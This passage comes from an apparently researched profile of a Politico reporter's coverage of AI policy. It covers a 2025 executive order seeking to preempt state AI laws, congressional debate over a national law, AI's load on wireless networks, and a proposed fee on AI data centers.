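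In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at preempting state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* reported that the Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to list the state laws it considered onerous. Politico's podcast *Why Trump is fighting states over AI* (2025) featured Miller and Bordelon. Tech companies were still pressing Congress for a national law in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

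No confirmed story by Hendel covers the FCC's inquiry, the executive order, AI chips or export controls. The Politico reporters named as covering these attempts to override state AI laws are his colleagues, even where the proposals involved broadband grants and the FCC.

### AI in wireless networks

One article with Hendel's byline, *AI is coming for our wireless networks*, has AI as its main subject. Prowly lists it above his June 2025 item on the Supreme Court ruling, and the list appears to run from newest to oldest, so the article probably came out later. It is unclear what Hendel reported in it. The subject was already familiar in Washington, where the House telecom subcommittee had held a hearing on AI in communications on June 4, 2025, and published the record as *AI in the Everyday*.

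Smart glasses, drones and AI apps on phones all send data over mobile networks, and CSIS's *6G and AI* expects such devices to change what those networks have to carry. Phone companies also use AI to manage that traffic. *Wireless & AI*, a 2026 wireless industry report, predicts that AI will strain existing networks before the end of the decade. Phone companies have an interest in that forecast because it supports their case for more spectrum.

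Congress has continued to treat AI and telecom together. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Asad Ramzanali suggested a minimum fee for AI data centers, modeled on the franchise fees that local governments can charge cable companies. The fee would give towns bargaining power when a developer wants to build a data center.
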